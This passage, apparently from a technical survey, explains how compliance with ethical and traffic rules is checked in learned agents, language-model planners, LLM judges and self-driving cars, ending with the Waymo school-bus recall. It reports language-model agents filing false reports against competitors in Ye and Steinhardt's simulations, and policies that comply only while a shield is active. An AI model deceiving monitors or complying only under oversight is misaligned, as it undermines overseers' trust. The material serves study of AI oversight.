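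In the logic behind this check, an agent is obliged to behave in a certain way if every policy that maximises its reward guarantees that behaviour. This definition is unusual because the reward determines the obligation. If the reward favours flying over the playground, the drone has no obligation in this sense to avoid it. The check therefore shows designers only whether their reward produces the behaviour they want.

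If the policy fails the check, a second program adjusts it without changing the reward function. At each step, the program can calculate which small changes to the policy would most increase the probability of compliance and which would most increase the reward. The researchers tried averaging the two sets of changes. They also tried having the program improve compliance when the policy was below the threshold and reward when it was above.

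| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Near 0 | 142 |
| Adjusted by averaging | Almost 1 | Just below 110 |
| Adjusted by alternating | Around 0.75 | Almost 120 |

Alternating to meet the threshold reduced the reward by about 15%. The probability of compliance kept moving slightly above and below 0.75, so a team would have to check the final policy before using it. A threshold of 0.75 also permits the drone to cross the playground on one flight in four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that in practice the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk stakeholders accept.

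Another version of the rule allowed the drone to cross the playground if it first stopped at a checkpoint for a safety inspection. The best policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40 points, because the drone's action depended only on its current position, so it could not fly one way before the inspection and another way afterwards. A policy can follow a rule about past events only if its state records them. For the same reason, a learned policy for R3 would need a state that includes the time since the user fell.

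The researchers also trained agents behind a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, in 24 randomly generated grids. The rule was to avoid certain cells that contained a reward. Agents that learned only to maximize reward did not violate the rule while the shield was active. Without the shield, their average probability of compliance fell below 0.2. Adjusting the policy during training raised this probability, but on average it levelled off below the threshold of 0.75. Compliance behind a shield is therefore poor evidence about the policy itself, and a team that removes the shield needs to check the policy again.

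Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the method on a larger problem, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They built a model with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions from recorded attempts at the task. Checking an obligation took about 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor, which is fast enough to repeat after each round of training. However, the result covers the model, which only approximates the cart. The task is also much simpler than a home care robot's, since four numbers completely describe the cart and pole, while the robot has to deal with people, furniture and speech.

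Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build the rule into the learning process. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the rule. Their example is a home-care robot that gets more reward for finishing its morning tasks quickly. The fastest order might put breakfast before the shower, but on most days people expect to shower first. Medication should also follow breakfast, except on fasting days. It is hard to design a single reward that captures all these expectations, so the researchers express them as separate logical constraints.

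The algorithm provably reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small permitted change would improve. A very different policy might satisfy the same rule and earn more reward. The method does not yet handle conflicts between rules, and the experiments use small sample models.

### Filtering a policy's actions

In 2021, Neufeld and Bartocci's team built a supervisor that filters a learned policy's actions without changing the policy. At every step, a theorem prover uses the current state and the list of possible actions to determine which actions the rules forbid. The policy then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

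The team tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the title character earns points by eating food pellets in a maze. Two ghosts normally kill him on contact, but for a while after he eats a power pellet, he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" rule forbids him to eat either ghost, and the "vegetarian" rule protects only the blue one.

The rule is about eating ghosts, but the policy only chooses directions, so further rules have to connect the two. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is vulnerable and within one cell of Pac-Man's next position. This is deliberately cautious, because the ghost might move away.

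The researchers trained a "hungry" policy that learned to eat ghosts and a "safe" one that avoided them, then ran 100 games in each setting.

| Policy and rule | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
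| Hungry, vegetarian, with danger zones | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Under the vegan rule, the hungry policy went from eating about 170 ghosts in 100 games to eating none. Its average score fell by 292 points, less than the 340 points per game it had earned from eating ghosts. The supervisor therefore took away few points beyond those earned by the forbidden behaviour.

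Other differences in the table are too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers added danger zones after the supervisor's log showed four places where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, for example because he was trapped in a corner. They report that this eliminated violations of the vegetarian rule, but the number of blue ghosts eaten fell only from one to zero in 100 games, which could easily be chance.

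The log is still useful for finding out why the violations happened. The supervisor checks only one move ahead, so it can let Pac-Man enter a corner from which every move breaks the rule. It then selects the action that satisfies the most rules relative to the number it violates. A shield could exclude such corners in advance, because it is computed by working backwards from violations through a model. The supervisor also missed a case in which Pac-Man ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same move, because the ghost was not yet vulnerable at the time of the check.

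The main advantage over training is that people can change the rules without retraining the policy. Later work combines the two approaches. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor during both training and play. Alcaraz proposes a system in which several advisors represent stakeholders such as the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer. A reasoning program weighs the advisors' arguments for and against applying a rule in the current context and passes its judgement to the learning agent.

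### When the checker has to learn the facts

The Pac-Man supervisor receives the exact position of each ghost, but a robot in a real room has to estimate such facts. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this estimation matters.

In a simulation, a robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid without entering the centre cell. The planner receives a camera image and the arm's position. A learned world model predicts the result of each push, and a probe reads the cube's predicted position from the model's internal numbers. A legal reasoner uses this position to check whether the push is allowed.

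The rules have an exception. When a sign turns yellow, the cube must visit a check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the arm may push it through the centre. Otherwise, the sign turns red, which creates contradictory duties about the centre cell. A further rule resolves the conflict by stopping the arm.

Each version of the planner ran 400 times. The version that discards every push it predicts to be illegal obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as a version that ignored the law. An illegal move turned the sign red and stopped the arm, so this version reached its goal in only 66.2% of runs. Keeping an extra margin for perception errors raised compliance to 88.7%, and the arm also reached its goal more often.

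Without the margin, about a third of the runs broke the law even though the planner removed every push it recognized as illegal. The researchers attribute such failures to errors in the world model and the probe, which give the reasoner false information. A proof that the reasoner applies the rules correctly would not have prevented them.

Waldner and colleagues also found that several faithful readings of the same rule gave drastically different rates of compliance. "Stay out of the centre cell" can apply to the cube's centre or to the whole cube, and a program can check it at intervals or along the entire path. If the rule covers only the cube's centre, almost 4.5 cm of the cube can enter the forbidden cell without a violation. A compliance rate for a learned controller therefore means little without the exact definition of a violation.

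### Checking plans written by language models

A language model can turn a request such as "make me lunch" into a list of actions. That list is a planned trace, so a program can compare it with the rules before the robot moves, even though nobody can read the reasons behind it. Suppose the model's plan is to look up the user's allergies, send them to a grocery service and fetch the pasta. The checker goes through four steps:

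1. It matches each step of the plan to an action that the rules mention. Here, the message to the grocery service counts as sharing medical data.
2. It looks up the relevant facts, such as whether the user has consented.
3. It tests the planned trace against each rule.
4. It approves the plan, blocks it or returns it to the language model with the rule it would break.

AgentSpec (2025) provides a language in which people write rules with a trigger, conditions and a response, much like SLEEC rules. RoboGuard (2025) uses a separate language model to adapt general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and express them in temporal logic. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these formulas. The check is exact, but if the language model mistranslates a rule, the program will enforce the wrong formula.

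Matching a plan to named actions is easier for some actions than others. A command to transfer money has separate fields for the amount and the recipient, so a program can check a spending limit reliably. An email has no field that records whether its text reveals an illness. If the checker receives only an action called "send email", it cannot apply the rule about medical data.

*Formal Raising* recommends setting rules for the points where a language model interacts with other software, such as tool use and memory. One of its examples is the rule `always (dangerousAction → authorized)`. A separate program sets `authorized` to true only after a person has given valid approval, so the check does not depend on the language model's own account of whether it asked for approval.

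An agent with these checks still needs verification before release. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose, the team builds guardrails for the running agent but must also verify that the agent complies with its SLEEC rules, and cannot deploy it if verification fails.

### Language models as judges of compliance

Some rules are hard to express as formulas because they depend on meaning. "Do not make deceptive claims about a product" is an example, because people can mislead in countless ways. A language model can judge whether an advertisement is deceptive, but it can be wrong.

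In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this kind of judgement in three simulations. Agents based on language models competed to market products, attract users to a chatbot or catch fish from a shared lake. The researchers adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. They set up half of the agents to behave well and half to behave badly.

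A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each agent had broken a rule. The researchers checked its verdicts against those of a more expensive model, GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the simulation, and GPT-5-mini reported too few violations in all three simulations.

Agreement of 85% means that 15 agents in 100 would receive different verdicts from the two judges. It doesn't show that 85% of the verdicts are correct, because two language models may make the same mistake, such as overlooking the same kind of misleading claim. To measure accuracy, people would have to label a sample of cases independently.

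The agents could also report one another for violations. If a single report was enough to remove an agent, the system often removed well-behaved agents, because some agents filed false reports against competitors. Ye and Steinhardt tried having a much smaller language model check each report first. They also tried giving each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed and f is the number it rejected. Every agent starts at 2/3. An agent with two confirmed and two rejected reports scores 4/7, or about 0.57. In a stricter version, each rejected report counts more than the one before. If the first counts as 3 and the second as 6, the same agent scores 4/14, or about 0.29. Reports from agents with low scores are less likely to trigger a check.

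The table compares the methods when the badly behaved agents were models trained on unrelated bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice. A value of 1 means the method was no better than removing agents at random, and higher values are better.

| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent after any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report with a small language model | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
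| Add the stricter reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The stricter score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. In 8 of the 12, it also needed less checking by the language model than the second method. However, the researchers used GPT-5-mini's verdicts to decide which removals were correct, so errors in those verdicts affect all these results.

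A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and anyone who accepts those assumptions can check each step. A language model's verdict is a measurement. People can only estimate how often such verdicts are right, and the estimate may not hold for a new topic or a new version of the model.

A known error rate can still make the verdicts useful. Suppose a judge flags 5% of 1,000 conversations. Tests on labelled examples show that it detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant conversations. The true share of violations, p, then satisfies:

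0.05 = 0.80p + 0.02(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 3.8%, or about 38 conversations. Of the 50 flagged conversations, about 31 contain violations and 19 do not, and the judge misses about 8 violations. This is a reasonable estimate of how common violations are, but it does not show which 19 flags are wrong.

If a language model decides whether a message contains medical data and a program then applies the rule about consent, the system's compliance can still only be measured, not proved. A correct program adds no errors, but it cannot fix a wrong label. Splitting the work this way makes failures easier to investigate, because people can test the labels and the rule separately.

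### Fairness rules for models that score people

Ethical rules also apply to models that assess people without acting on the world. *Formal Raising* describes how Priya and Rao combine deontic logic with temporal logic to state properties such as fairness and explainability. They used an automated theorem prover to evaluate a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

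A simple fairness rule might require a model to give the same risk score to any two defendants who differ only in race. A theorem prover can check whether the rule follows from a set of statements about the model.

Someone has to supply those statements. If they describe only the model's past scores, the proof covers only past cases. The rule is a hyperproperty, so an auditor would ideally also change one person's recorded race, run the model again and compare the two scores.

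Passing this test would not prove that the model is fair. A model that never receives a person's race passes automatically, even if it relies on an address closely linked to race. Other definitions of fairness compare error rates between groups, which requires statistics about many people.

### Formal Raising as a proposal

Most developers train a language model on large amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour. Aydin and colleagues have proposed "model raising", in which values are part of training from the start. *Formal Raising*, a proposal from October 2026, adds explicit ethical properties that a program can check during training, evaluation and use.

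Each property has a priority. The program compares two actions by counting their violations at each priority level, starting with the highest, and prefers the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. Some properties are strict, and the program rejects an action that violates a strict property if an alternative violates none.

In one example, an attacker asks for a person's location. Telling the truth would violate the rule against endangering life, which has priority 100, while lying would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore selects the lie, although nobody wrote an exception for this case. It still records that the lie violated truthfulness. If two actions have the same violations at every priority level, the program reports a tie, and a person can decide.

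A fixed priority order avoids the long lists of defeaters that SLEEC rules may need, but it can be too rigid. The example gives serious harm priority 90 and autonomy priority 70. Suppose the care robot's user falls and clearly refuses an ambulance. If the software classifies waiting as causing serious harm, the robot calls one at once, however small the actual risk, and overrides the refusal that R3 was meant to protect. The proposal acknowledges this possible limitation and suggests priorities that depend on context.

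The paper demonstrates the comparison of actions with a short program, but does not train a language model this way. It suggests using the program's results to produce training examples, adjust rewards and choose harder cases for later training. None of these steps would transfer a proof to the trained network, because a network can learn from many correctly ranked examples and still choose badly in the next case. The formal guarantee would apply only where the program also checks the model's actions during use, and only if the software describes the situation correctly.

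## Testing for violations in simulation

Testing can cover parts of a robot that proofs about its decision-making program leave out, such as the camera, the motors and any trained networks. In a simulator, engineers can run a robot's software through a fall, a fire or a near miss thousands of times without hurting anyone.

A test scenario specifies the starting positions, the weather, and how other people or vehicles move. The system under test then acts on its own and passes if the trace of the run meets a set criterion. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) criticize the criteria used in earlier driving tests, many of which passed any car that reached its destination without a collision, even if it ran red lights. A formal rule is a stricter criterion, because a program can check the simulated trace against the same formula that a monitor uses on a real road.

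### Searching for a violation

A formula can also guide the choice of the next scenario. Suppose the care robot must stay at least 0.5 m from its user, and testers change one detail of a scenario at a time.

| Scenario | Smallest distance | Verdict | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user crosses the kitchen slowly | 1.3 m | Pass | 0.8 m |
| The user walks faster | 0.9 m | Pass | 0.4 m |
| The user also steps out from behind the fridge door | 0.6 m | Pass | 0.1 m |
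| The user also turns back halfway | 0.4 m | Fail | −0.1 m |

The first three runs have the same verdict, but their robustness, the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a rule, shows that each change brought the robot closer to a violation. A search program can therefore keep each change and build on it. The search works poorly for rules with no natural margin, such as those about consent, because nothing indicates when a run is close to a violation.

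LawBreaker applies this kind of search to traffic law. It first lists the different ways to break a rule. For example, a rule might require the care robot to have the cooker off whenever a smoke alarm is sounding or a person is on the floor. The robot can break it by leaving the cooker on during an alarm or by leaving it on after a fall. In general, a rule of the form □((a ∨ b) → c) gives two targets, ◇(a ∧ ¬c) and ◇(b ∧ ¬c). The search then follows these steps:

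1. It generates 20 random scenarios.
2. It runs each one in the simulator and records the trace.
3. It calculates how close each trace came to each target.
4. If a trace hits a target, it saves the scenario and removes the target from the list. For each remaining target, it keeps the scenario that came closest.
5. It combines and alters these scenarios to make 20 new ones, changing details such as positions, speeds, weather and types of vehicle.
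6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 up to 20 times, which gives at most 420 runs.

Sun and colleagues calculate each target's robustness and try to raise it, which is equivalent to lowering the law's robustness. If a car reaches 85 km/h where the law requires less than 80, the target's robustness is 5 and the law's is −5.

### What LawBreaker found

The team tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, the driving system that REDriver later corrected, against 24 Chinese traffic laws.

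| | Apollo 5.0 | Apollo 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws violated | 12 | 14 |
| Tests that led to an accident | 77 | 96 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the newer version's worse record to a deep-learning component that made it drive more aggressively. In some tests Apollo rushed through a yellow light and caused a crash. In others it hesitated at the yellow light and then crossed on red.

The guided search did only slightly better than random testing. Across three road layouts and both versions of Apollo, it hit an average of 23 of the 82 targets per set of 420 runs, while random scenarios hit 20. Guidance helps less when a system breaks many rules in ordinary traffic, because random tests already reveal most of the faults.

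The team could express 57 of the 60 relevant laws as formulas but could test only 24, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and traffic lights with arrows. The team could test none of the 12 highway laws. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adding real-world traffic signs and automatic rule checkers to a simulator used to evaluate driving decisions. It reports that most such simulators do not represent traffic rules explicitly.

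Some of the reported violations also depend on how the team formalized the law. The Chinese rule allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car at the stop line to move within two time steps if nobody else has priority. A car that waits longer therefore violates the formula without doing anything the quoted rule forbids. Sun and colleagues count such behaviour as a violation, although they classify it as inefficient rather than dangerous.

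### Newer tools

The tools published in 2026 break more of the rules they test.

| Tool | System tested | Rules tested | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBreaker (2022) | Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 | 24 | 14 |
| ROMAN (2026) | Apollo 8.0 | 81 | 81 |
| SLaFE (2026) | Apollo 7.0 | 10 | 10 |

These figures do not show that Apollo became worse, because the tools use different sets of rules and better search methods. In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 12,800 scenarios from LawBreaker to generate new ones with several interacting vehicles. At T-junctions, ROMAN's scenarios led to an average of 9.9 violations each, compared with 4.9 for LawBreaker and 9.1 for a more recent tool called ABLE.

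ROMAN also directs the search towards serious violations. A language model scores the severity and frequency of each violation from 0 to 4, and the tool multiplies the two scores and divides by 4. A fatal but rare violation (4 and 1) gets the same weight as a moderate one (2 and 2). Giving them equal weight is an ethical judgement built into the formula.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, present SLaFE, which uses a language model to turn a law into a region of the road that the car must not enter under certain conditions. The search scores a scenario by the share of the car's reachable area that lies in this region:

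score = reachable area inside the forbidden region / total reachable area

SLaFE then moves other vehicles to make the lawful area smaller or to clear a path into the forbidden region. When a scenario seems likely to lead to a violation of one rule, the tool also tries it on similar rules. SLaFE found violations of all ten rules, needing an average of 5.5 simulations and 5.1 minutes for each. Without sharing scenarios between rules, it found violations of nine and needed an average of 11.7 simulations.

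A search that shrinks the lawful area can produce scenarios in which other vehicles leave the car no lawful option. A violation in such a scenario is weak evidence of how well the car chooses, so testers should check whether a lawful path existed before they count the violation as a fault.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also found speeding, stop-sign and traffic-light violations in Apollo, more than an earlier tool did. These studies tested open-source software in simulators, so they do not show how often commercial self-driving cars break the law. Companies may also find such tools hard to adopt. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) considered one violation-seeking tool promising, but many of their scenarios came from recorded drives, which their software could not freely alter.

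### When the judge is wrong

Automatic failure labels can also be wrong. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes 1,000 runs of a testing tool called DriveFuzz, which reported at least one failure in 169 of them. The researchers reviewed these 169 cases by hand and found that 13 had the wrong combination of failure labels and another 19 were uncertain, together almost a fifth of the cases. The review covered only reported failures, so it does not show how many the tool missed.

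A single verdict can also hide which violation matters most. The benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) ranks its rules and gives each a weight. A car that collides and passes too close to something on its right gets an error value of 2³ + 2⁰ = 9. If four rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, breaking the first is worse than breaking the other three together, because their weights add up to only 7.

### How much clean runs prove

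LawBreaker searches for unusual scenarios, so its results do not show how often violations would occur in normal use. A search that finds no violations does not establish a low rate either. To estimate a rate, testers have to sample scenarios at random from a distribution that resembles actual use, or correct for how the sampled distribution differs from it.

Suppose each independent run violates a rule with probability p. The probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is 5% or less, a clean record would be surprising, and testers can rule out that value of p at 95% confidence:

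(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 750 | About 0.4% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If one of the runs contains a violation, testers need about 4.7/p runs for the same bound, or 47,000 for a bound of 1 in 10,000. If they fix the fault instead, they have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested different software. The runs must also be independent, because running a deterministic program 30,000 times in the same scenario provides no more evidence than running it once.

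SLEEC@run.time, the rule enforcer for the rehabilitation robot, made no errors in 750 test cases, which supports an upper bound of about 0.4% on its error rate. If the robot made 200 such decisions a day, an error rate at that bound would mean almost one mistake a day. The bound applies only to the distribution tested, in which De Sanctis and colleagues gave the conditions random values. If the software fails only for a combination of values that was rare in the tests but is common among patients on a particular ward, the error rate there could be much higher.

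When a rule depends on only a few conditions, testers can check every combination instead of relying on statistics. The rule about a patient who has stopped exercising has three exceptions, so there are eight combinations to test when the rule applies. If the software's answer depends on nothing else, eight correct answers prove that it handles this rule as intended.

De Sanctis and colleagues also describe checking a set of rules with random inputs and an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. One invariant is that the robot must never receive orders to open and close the door at the same time. Testers don't need to work out the expected answer for each case, so an invariant can expose a contradiction they missed when reading the rules.

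Random traffic can reveal faults that a list of scenarios misses. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in dynamic traffic at the Mcity test facility. It estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. One fault appeared only when a merging vehicle was in a particular position relative to the car. Another involved yielding the right of way, a limitation already described in the software's manual.

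### Estimating rare violations by splitting

Random testing takes many simulations to find a rare violation. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) reduces the number needed by reaching the violation in stages.

They simulated a four-second lane change in which a car has to avoid an obstacle and two other vehicles. The only thing that varied between runs was the error in what the car perceived. To make these errors realistic, the researchers trained a statistical model on 65,500 records from a real lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The model reproduced how often the detection software missed a vehicle or misjudged its position. The method has five steps:

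1. Simulate 250 runs and calculate the robustness of each.
2. Discard the 25 safest runs, and set a threshold that the other 225 have fallen below.
3. Replace each discarded run. To do this, pick one of the 225 at random, copy it up to the moment it first fell below the threshold, and simulate the rest with new random errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with lower thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, the boundary of a violation.
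5. Multiply the share of runs kept at each stage, then multiply the result by the share of the final runs that violate the rule.

Step 3 works because the robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin in the run so far, and this can't rise. Each copied run's robustness therefore stays below the threshold whatever happens next.

Step 5 multiplies conditional probabilities. Each stage keeps 225 of 250 runs, so a run already below the previous threshold has an estimated 90% chance of getting below the new one. After 44 stages, the product is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. Finding a violation that happens once in 20,000 runs takes about 94 stages, or 250 full simulations and about 2,350 partial ones. Random testing would need an average of 20,000 full simulations to see it once.

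The researchers tested four traffic rules and compared their estimates with the results of 100,000 ordinary simulations.

| Rule | 100,000 ordinary runs | Adaptive splitting | 250 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Do not obstruct the flow of traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0% |

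Splitting gave useful estimates for the first three rules, but its estimate for the rarest violation was about seven times too high. The reference value for that rule is also uncertain, because it is based on only about five violations in 100,000 runs, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. The method was also sensitive to the number of runs discarded at each stage. If that number was too low or too high, all the runs could end up with the same robustness, and the program could not continue because there were no safer runs to discard.

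Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate. In one version, the simulated sensors missed half of all obstacles. For the safe-distance rule, this version estimated a violation rate of about 1 in 70 million, although the true rate was about 1 in 110. The simulated sensor errors were so unlike the real ones that a few runs dominated the correction.

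### Comparing tests with proofs

| | Testing in simulation | Proof about a model |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The software itself, often with simulated sensor data | A simpler description of the design |
| Situations covered | Those the tests produce | All those the model allows |
| What success establishes | A bound on the violation rate, if the tests are a suitable random sample | No violation in the model |
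| Why a reported violation may not be real | The simulator is inaccurate | The model allows something that cannot happen |

The conflict between R2 and the original R3 arises only when a smoke alarm sounds within two minutes of a fall, so it is much easier to find by proof than by simulation. Suppose testers simulate random days, and a fall and an alarm each happen independently on 1 day in 100. Both happen on 1 day in 10,000, and the chance that the alarm then comes in the right two minutes of that day is about 2 in 1,440. Testers would have to simulate an average of at least seven million days to see the conflict once, while a model checker can find it directly from the rules.

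Testing is better at finding delays that nobody put in the model. For example, running the care robot's software on recordings of muffled speech can reveal that the software takes a minute to process an answer. Testers can also turn a model checker's counterexample into a test scenario. Manas and colleagues consider simulation and real-world testing essential alongside formal methods for self-driving cars.

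### The gap between the simulator and the world

Simulated tests, like proofs, depend on assumptions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real-world run. The gap can hide real failures and produce false alarms that lead engineers to investigate faults in the simulator.

LawBreaker's tests illustrate both risks. Apollo's perception software was still under development, so the researchers gave Apollo the exact positions of other vehicles. As a result, a car that would have failed to detect a pedestrian in the rain could pass. Delays between the simulator and Apollo could also cause violations that would not happen on a road. Sun and colleagues repeated every reported problem at least three times, which removes chance failures but not faults that the simulator reproduces every time.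 They acknowledge that the simulator may still have caused some of the problems.

A simulator does not have to be realistic in every respect. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, judged realism by the purpose of the test. A simulator with crude lighting may be good enough to test when a car changes lanes but not whether its camera detects a person in shadow. This principle is sound, but testers have to know which details matter. For example, a shadow can also affect the decision to change lanes if it makes the camera miss another car.

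Another response is to put more real data into the simulator, as Innes and Ramamoorthy did with lidar errors. This helps only with the effects the data captures. They held the starting positions and the behaviour of other traffic fixed, and they acknowledge that their model of sensor errors may be inaccurate.

Engineers can also test with real hardware. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ran hundreds of matched tests in four settings: pure simulation, a physical vehicle connected to a simulator, mixed reality (real surroundings combined with virtual objects) and the real world. Of the three substitutes for real-world testing, only mixed reality reproduced the failures seen in the real world. The researchers conclude that tests should retain the complexity of real sensor data. Such tests need a vehicle and a place to drive it, so engineers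 can run far fewer of them than pure simulations.

The software may also change between the simulator and the vehicle. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* described compressing neural networks to fit a vehicle's hardware and then retesting them in simulation. The study found that such techniques reduce the gap but do not remove it.

Differences between simulation and reality matter more when a simulation finds no violations than when it finds one. If a simulated car runs a red light, engineers can check on a test track whether the real car does too, but they cannot recreate a failure that the simulator never produced. Suppose glare blinds a car's camera on 1 trip in 1,000 and makes it run a red light, but the simulator does not model glare. Thirty thousand simulated trips without a violation would support an upper bound of 1 violation per 10,000 trips for the simulated car, while the real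 car would break the rule ten times as often.

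## Checking compliance after deployment

If a simulator doesn't model glare, engineers will first learn from real driving that glare makes a car run red lights. Records from deployed systems also cover things that engineers rarely model, such as later software updates and advice from remote staff. The records can show how often a system breaks a rule in use, but only if someone notices the violations and counts the times the rule applied.

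### Crash rates and violation rates

Most published figures on driverless cars are crash counts. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of driving without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

A crash rate is the number of crashes per unit of distance driven, while a violation rate is the share of times a rule applied that the car broke it. A car can do well on one and badly on the other, as two series of events near schools show.

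On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica, California. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the child had minor injuries and that Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The crash doesn't by itself show that the car broke a rule. In Austin, Texas, Waymo cars did break a rule by repeatedly driving past stopped school buses, but they hit nobody.

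When journalists asked about the buses, Waymo told The Independent that its cars had one-twelfth as many crashes with injured pedestrians as human drivers. That figure is relevant because the bus rule exists to stop cars from hitting children, but it averages over all driving, and stopped school buses make up a small part of that. The lack of collisions at the buses is also weak evidence of safety. Even if every illegal pass had a 5% chance of hitting a child, which would be a very high risk, there would be about a 29% chance of no collisions in 24 passes (0.95²⁴).

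### A clear rule and a wrong priority

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The rule is roughly □(signalsActive → ¬passBus), and it contains no vague term like "sufficient distance". Before deployment, Waymo's engineers had programmed the cars to stop for these buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the failure. The software was also designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

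The earlier software already had the features for making way, but this behaviour appeared only with the new predictions, so the fault resembles the conflict between R2 and R3. A check like those on the BDI agents would include the case where the car believes both that the bus's signals are active and that the car is in the bus's way. The check could have found the wrong priority whatever the prediction software did, provided that engineers had written the choice between the two aims in a form it could search. Road tests of the earlier release could easily have missed the fault.

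### Who noticed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens its own investigation |
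| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The federal regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from the news. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report as the basis for the first investigation. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

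The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its bus cameras, which film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November. An assistant chief of the district's police said that bus drivers had not reported any of them. Under a city ordinance, the district mails each violation notice to the vehicle's registered owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains, so these notices went to Waymo.

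Waymo's own monitoring also worked to some extent. According to the recall report, field monitoring identified the first known event, on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The report doesn't show whether Waymo would have issued a recall without outside pressure. It links only 12 citations to the defect, but there were 19 violations in Austin alone, so some of the Austin violations may have had another cause.

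The cameras mattered because they did not depend on the car's interpretation of the scene. A camera on the bus films a violation even when the car's software has wrongly classified proceeding as permitted and so would not normally record one. But the district found a pattern in the footage only after looking for one.

### After the fix

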